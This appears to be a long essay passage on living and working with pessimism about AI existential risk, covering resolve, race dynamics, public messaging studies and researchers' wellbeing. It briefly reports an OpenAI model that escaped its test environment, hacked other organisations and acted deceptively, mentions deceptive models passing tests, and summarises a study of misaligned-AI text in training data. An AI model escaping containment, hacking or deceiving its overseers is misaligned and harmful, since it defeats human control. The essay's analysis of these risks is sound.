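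One worry about pessimism is that people who expect everyone to die may feel they have nothing to lose by lying, breaking the law or using violence. The worry is partly correct, because a high estimate of doom makes gambles look better, though it doesn't change the value of a modest, reliable project. Suppose a reckless scheme has a 5% chance of making humanity safe and a 95% chance of destroying whatever hope is left. Judged only by humanity's chance of survival, the scheme is an improvement if that chance is now 1%, but a disaster if it is 50%.

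The best reply is that both of the pessimist's numbers are probably wrong. If humanity's chance of survival is actually 20%, the scheme cuts it to 5%. If the scheme has a 0.5% chance of working instead of 5%, it halves even the pessimist's 1%. Yudkowsky thought such overestimates were normal. He wrote that in an untested field like this one, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working actually has none. He gave no data for that figure, but people do tend to overrate their own plans. And if a hundred people consider the same gamble, the one who takes it has probably underestimated humanity's chances or overestimated the scheme's.

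Harmful acts also damage other people's work. Yudkowsky argued that if good people lie about how much hope there is, nobody will have reason to believe them when a real opportunity appears and they need to coordinate. Public panic would also make people associate the danger with those who can't control themselves.

One reader objected that survival matters more than dignity, and that people should break ethical rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the odds. Another replied that people judge such tiny improvements so badly that they often mistake harm for benefit. The reply is convincing because such estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish a gain of 0.001% from a loss of the same size, while the harm to the victims is certain.

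Ladish thought that most violent plans were "really dumb and unlikely to work". A reader pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many careful ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

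Yudkowsky rules out extreme acts because they wouldn't work. That argument can't restrain people who are convinced that theirs would, and they are the people who most need restraining. A firm rule against harming others is safer because it doesn't depend on their judgement of the odds.

### Can you resolve to do what you expect not to achieve?

Even if the effort is worthwhile, it is unclear whether someone who expects to fail can be wholehearted about it. William James discussed a related question in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's example was a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought him guilty even if the ship arrived safely.

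James replied that people may sometimes believe what they want to when the evidence can't settle the matter. The choice has to be real to them, important, and unavoidable. He added that faith in a fact can help create the fact. In another essay from the same period, he described a mountaineer who can escape only by a dangerous leap and is more likely to make it if he is confident.

The example of a mountaineer who is more likely to make a jump if he is confident gives little support to a pessimist who would like to believe that humanity will survive. Pessimists think the evidence does bear on the question, and that it points the other way. One person's private confidence also does almost nothing to make AI safe. Evidentialists, who hold that belief should follow evidence alone, can object even to the mountaineer's confidence. Its benefits may give him a reason to want it, but they don't show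 that he will make the jump, and if he overrates his chances he may leap when he should have waited for rescue.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić has a more precise answer, because he separates beliefs about our own actions from beliefs about everything else. In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), he considers a smoker who decides to quit, knowing that most people who quit have needed several attempts, often as many as eight to ten. Believing she will succeed goes against the evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, her decision hardly seems serious. Deciding only to try wouldn't help. If trying means resisting cigarettes when she badly wants one, it is just as hard as quitting, and if it allows her to give in, she has decided almost nothing.

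Marušić concludes that she should believe she will quit, provided that quitting is worth the effort and is up to her, meaning that she can fail only by ceasing to try. She can settle whether she will quit by deciding, while an observer has to predict it. He developed this view in his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He argues that treating your own future conduct as something that merely happens to you is close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, a denial of your own freedom.

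He does not think that people should ignore the evidence. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with Marshall, he gives the example of a marathon that allots its places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running the race. You can't decide to win the lottery, so your plans have to allow for losing it. But if running is up to you, you can't treat your own persistence as another lottery. You can use the evidence that you might give up to judge how hard it will be, and therefore how much you need to train.

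This explains most of how someone can work hard on existential risk while expecting to fail. "I will work on this for the next ten years" is largely a decision, but "Humanity will survive" is a prediction, and resolve doesn't entitle anyone to believe it. Someone can therefore be completely committed to the work and still expect the worst. It is also honest to say that you are trying to prevent a catastrophe, because other people or bad luck could stop you. Marušić thinks it is less honest to promise only to try when success depends only on your own persistence, because "try" hides the fact that you can choose whether to persist.

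Many philosophers reject his claim that we may believe things about ourselves against the evidence. In *Hope*, Rioux argues that a serious decision needs only hope, which she describes as believing that something is possible but not certain, wanting it, and keeping your attention on the possibility. Her example is Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise but decides to run a marathon. She doesn't believe that she will manage it, or that she won't. But she hires a coach, finds a running partner and tries different training plans, so it would be odd to call her decision insincere.

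Rioux's view fits the motto better, since it lets people commit themselves without making an exception to pessimism of the intellect. Her kind of hope is also much weaker than what Akash called epistemic hope, the belief that a plan will probably work. Marušić might answer that Betsy has left open whether she will run, and so hasn't fully decided. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further, arguing that intending to do something simply is believing, for practical reasons, that you will do it. But a person can organise years of effort around a goal while admitting that she may give up, which suggests that this standard for a serious intention is too strict.

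Predicting your own behaviour is also useful in practice. A gambler who knows only that quitting will be hard may decide to rely on willpower and keep visiting the casino to see his friends. If he accepts that he will probably fail that way, he has a much stronger reason to have himself banned. Marušić allows for predictions in cases like this, but such cases are common in any long and discouraging project. Someone who has burned out before should expect it to happen again, and can plan for it by resting, sharing the work, and making sure the work can continue without them.

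## Do bleak forecasts help or harm the work?

A bleak forecast may warn people in time, or it may convince them that there is no point in trying. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (2024), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, distinguishes pessimism about solving alignment from pessimism about humanity's ability to decide together not to build an AI that might wipe it out. He thinks undue pessimism about such restraint is much more dangerous because it is more likely to be self-fulfilling.

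### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Alignment is mostly a technical problem, and what people think about it doesn't change how hard it is. But restraint depends on trust, because a company or country that expects its rivals to race ahead has less reason to hold back.

Suppose two AI developers must each choose whether to race or hold back. Holding back is worth 10 to a developer if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Racing is worth 6 either way. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, so it is the better choice only if p is above 60%. If both developers put the probability at 50%, holding back is worth only 5 and both will race. If both put it at 70%, holding back is worth 7 and both will hold back. The two cases differ only in the forecast, so the developers in the first case race because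 their forecast is gloomier.

The example also shows the argument's limits. Lowering the estimate from 40% to 20% makes no difference, because the developers would race at either estimate. And if racing against a rival that holds back were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be better whatever the developers believed about each other. They would then need enforceable penalties, and more trust wouldn't help. Misplaced trust also does harm, because a developer that holds back alone gets nothing. Inspections that let each developer see what the other is doing are therefore a better way to raise the estimate than encouragement.

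Häggström's real example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to race towards AI with human-level general abilities. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment, but thought China's Communist Party would never hold back unless an obviously superior United States forced it to. Häggström calls this combination "super dangerous". Together, the two views make racing look both safe and unavoidable.

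He concedes that pessimism about alignment could also be partly self-fulfilling, because it might demoralise researchers. But he expects them to keep working, since the nature of advanced intelligence is one of the most interesting questions anyone can ask. That is plausible for people already absorbed in the subject, but less convincing for funders and for students choosing a career, who have other good options.

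Bleak forecasts could also directly make alignment harder, because language models learn from text that includes predictions of AI turning against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several fairly small models from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of the training data, raised the figure to 51%. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered it to 31%, and adding documents about AI behaving well lowered it to 9%.

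The harmful effect of the added documents was weak, and it disappeared on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained with the added documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good examples carried over to questions without matching documents and mostly survived the further training. Developers can therefore deal with the problem by adding good examples to their data, without anyone having to stop publishing grim forecasts.

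### Should experts say how bad they think it is?

Häggström used to wish that Yudkowsky had shown more humility when he announced "Death with Dignity", because many alignment researchers admired him and might lose heart. He changed his mind because of a graph by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The graph, published in June 2023, shows five levels of how hard alignment might be: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo project, P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) and impossible. Olah recommends spreading one's probability across the levels and then trying to narrow it down, because each level calls for different work.

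Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes what safety work would involve in three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are nearly sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, the safety problem is essentially unsolvable, and safety researchers would need to prove this and raise the alarm so that institutions can stop dangerous AI from being built.

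Häggström argues that if decades of work have convinced Yudkowsky that alignment is very hard, other people need to know. Pretending to hold the more common view would have strengthened a consensus that might lead a developer to release an unsafe AI that had looked safe in the laboratory. Häggström finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but thinks the most anyone can ask of an expert is an honest judgement.

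Good news about today's models doesn't rule out a pessimistic scenario, which could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program. In his view, developers haven't yet had to oversee systems whose work is too complex for humans to check, or done much training on tasks that reward gaining power and resources over long periods.

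Someone can rate alignment as fairly easy on Olah's scale, though, and still expect disaster because too few people will do the work in time. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even at this level of difficulty, everyone would probably die unless governments and developers took the risk more seriously.

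Frankness about restraint is riskier, since saying that rivals won't cooperate may discourage them from cooperating. But experts who exaggerated the odds of cooperation would lose credibility, as Yudkowsky warned about false hope in general. It is better to make the forecast conditional. "They will race unless each can inspect the other" is just as bleak as "they will race", but it also shows people what to work on.

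### Does expecting the worst impair performance?

Low expectations and anxiety often go with poor performance, but some people use them to do well, a strategy psychologists call defensive pessimism. Before a test or presentation, they expect a bad result, often worse than their record justifies, and imagine what could go wrong so they can prepare for it. Gramsci described something similar in his 1929 letter about picturing the worst.

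In Norem and Cantor's *Defensive pessimism* (1986), the first experiment indicated that people who use the strategy can keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating. In the second, participants performed worse if the researchers interfered with their use of the strategy, but not if they were left alone. A companion paper by Norem and Cantor (1986) compared how optimists and defensive pessimists protect themselves from failure. Optimists did so after the event, while defensive pessimists seemed to do so beforehand, through how they approached the task.

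These experiments suggest that telling an anxious colleague to cheer up can backfire. They don't show that pessimism would help a cheerful colleague, because the people who benefited already coped this way. The results also apply only partly to AI safety. Someone who imagines failing a test can study, and will soon find out whether it worked. A researcher who imagines human extinction may find nothing comparable to do, and might wait years for feedback. The strategy probably works best on the parts of the job that resemble a test, such as looking for flaws in an experiment before running it.

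### What gloomy messages do to the public

The largest relevant experiment is about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also offered participants a tedious number-screening task of up to eight pages, and paid for a real tree for each page completed.

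Gloomy messages about climate change made people 12.1% more willing to share information about it than the control condition did, the largest increase from any intervention. But the messages also reduced the number of trees people planted, perhaps because they made planting a few trees seem futile. Among people who doubted climate change, they also seemed to reduce support for climate policies.

That explanation is uncertain because gloom wasn't the only intervention that reduced planting. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation did too, although it raised support for policies more than any other intervention. The interventions that reduced planting also took longest, so participants may have had less time or patience left, but some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The safest conclusion is that people willing to spread an alarming message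 may not be willing to do anything harder. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap among 1,654 American parents, in whom emotional letters about the climate increased empathy without consistently changing behavior.

Researchers have also begun to test messages about AI risk. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article. The fearful article raised estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others,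 but the differences between the articles were too small to be reliable. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work.

These results fit the motto quite well, since fear made the danger seem real and confidence in a remedy made people want it. But Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone might explain the differences.

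Other message tests suggest that talk of extinction often fails to persuade people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

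Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the evidence for a warning mattered more than its theme. In July, the company warned participants of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which did little to convince conservatives. In August, it described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively, and participants took the danger much more seriously. Focus groups are too small to measure the size of the effect, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn people honestly, because a documented incident is also better evidence than a famous person's opinion.

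Most of these studies measured what people think or intend. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) shows why that can mislead. In its experiments, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points, but the things that changed people's minds did not necessarily get them to act.

### Do these results apply to professionals?

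Unlike the public, people who work on AI risk already know the arguments and have the job of acting on them. Many chose that job because a warning of mortal danger moved them. Trippenbach and colleagues call the AI safety community unusual in being able to hear such warnings and stay effective. A message that makes the average person look away might therefore not make a researcher do so.

The little direct evidence suggests that one more bleak message hardly changes experts' minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described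 experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts' concern rose slightly after they read articles about safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

Neither survey measured whether the experts then worked harder, changed projects or gave up, so nobody knows how much a bleak forecast demoralises professionals. If it does demoralise them, the most likely cause is years of living with the forecast, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce.

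### When hope or gloom distorts the forecast

Following the motto means keeping judgement separate from resolve, which is hard. Hope can inflate people's estimates of success, because it is easier to spend years on a project if you think it will work. Employers can add to the problem. One reader of a post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, worried that AI companies select for extreme optimism whether or not it is warranted. Another reader agreed, and said this made it more notable that so many well-informed people at those companies, including Barak, were deeply concerned.

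As a remedy, Häggström endorsed only one kind of optimism in 2017, which is to form a well-calibrated view of the future, accept that the future isn't "written in stone", and then act on the assumption that what people do today may improve the odds. This nearly restates the motto. It gives people a reason to act without requiring them to raise their estimate of success.

Pessimism can also distort judgement. Pessimists often say they would be relieved to be wrong, but Violet Hour, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this is true only up to a point. They would be glad if a reasonable forecast happened not to come true, but might be much less glad to learn that they had reasoned badly, that their projects mattered less than they thought, or that their community's whole outlook was mistaken. A reader added that some people have staked their identity, reputation or career on the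 pessimistic belief. Violet Hour claims only that pessimists, like optimists, may resist correction, not that they reason worse.

Temperament may also influence people's forecasts. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which people who were less neurotic and less lonely tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show whose views are more accurate. Pessimists and optimists can both guard against the influence of temperament by writing down in advance what evidence would change their estimate of the risk.

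### Is pessimism unproductive?

Three weeks after "Death with Dignity", *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* argued that the prevailing gloom was counterproductive. It said that people are tired of hearing about crises and ignore any that seem unlikely or inevitable, so getting them to act requires giving the impression that the chance of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do. The post asks pessimists to be truthful and not to exaggerate. It also accuses them of dismissing every hopeful proposal to win an argument about how serious the danger was, and of continuing after they had won. It recommends that people stop debating the number with anyone who already accepts a risk above 5%, and work together on an approach that both sides find plausible. The 95% limit is a reasonable guess about psychology but a poor rule for deciding what to do, since even a risk above 95% can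 be worth reducing.

One reader replied that pessimism is useful because it helps people decide what to do. If a researcher's approach is hopeless, convincing them of this frees them to try something better. If alignment is five times as hard as people hope, trying many things at once may work, but if it is 100,000 times as hard, they will have to focus on the few approaches with any chance. The same reader admitted that critics may be too sure an approach is hopeless, reject a wrong idea that would have led to a useful one, or discourage a few researchers so much that they quit. Another reader wrote that misplaced pessimism about a workable approach is just as destructive as misplaced optimism.

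This reply is convincing when the pessimism is specific. "This method will fail because a deceptive model could pass the test" gives a researcher something to fix or a reason to move on. "Nothing will work" gives them neither, and is much harder to check. Pessimists can also be right that their preferred solution will fail but wrong about the outcome. The post gives the example of climate campaigners, who grew despondent when governments failed to tax or regulate carbon effectively. The post argues that their work still helped bring about the energy policies that made solar power cheap.

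### The toll on people

A bleak forecast can be hard to live with, even if it is accurate, but dread doesn't necessarily stop people working or make them change course. Willison (2023) quotes a journalist's account of visiting Anthropic, where "dread was a dominant theme". The journalist felt like a food writer at a fashionable restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Anthropic's staff nevertheless carried on building AI.

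Barak addressed his post, *You will be OK*, to young people frightened about AI. He advised them to concentrate on the futures they could influence and not dwell on a catastrophe they couldn't prevent, just as Americans and Russians got on with their lives under the threat of nuclear war. He gave the same advice to people whose job is to reduce the risk, himself included, because constant worry is bad for their health and their work. He still wanted governments and companies to prepare for the worst.

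Readers objected most to the title, since nobody can promise that everyone will be OK. Barak added a note in January 2026 explaining that he meant it partly as a prediction of the most likely outcome and partly as a working hypothesis for daily life. The working hypothesis is good advice even for someone who rejects the prediction. A person who thinks doom is likely can still save money, make friends and take holidays, because those choices help if the world survives and do little harm if it doesn't. Mixing the hypothesis with the prediction is a mistake, because anyone who needs to believe the prediction to stay calm has a motive to ignore evidence against it.

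A MIRI employee objected on more personal grounds. He wrote that young people were reacting to uncertainty about their jobs, their families and everything else they had to plan for while experts contradicted one another, not overreacting to a remote danger. He also resented being told to lighten up by someone who was earning a fortune from what might be humanity's biggest mistake. Barak accepted that he had addressed only some of people's fears. His advice about worry is most useful to people who already know what they can do about the risk, and many of his readers were still trying to work that out.
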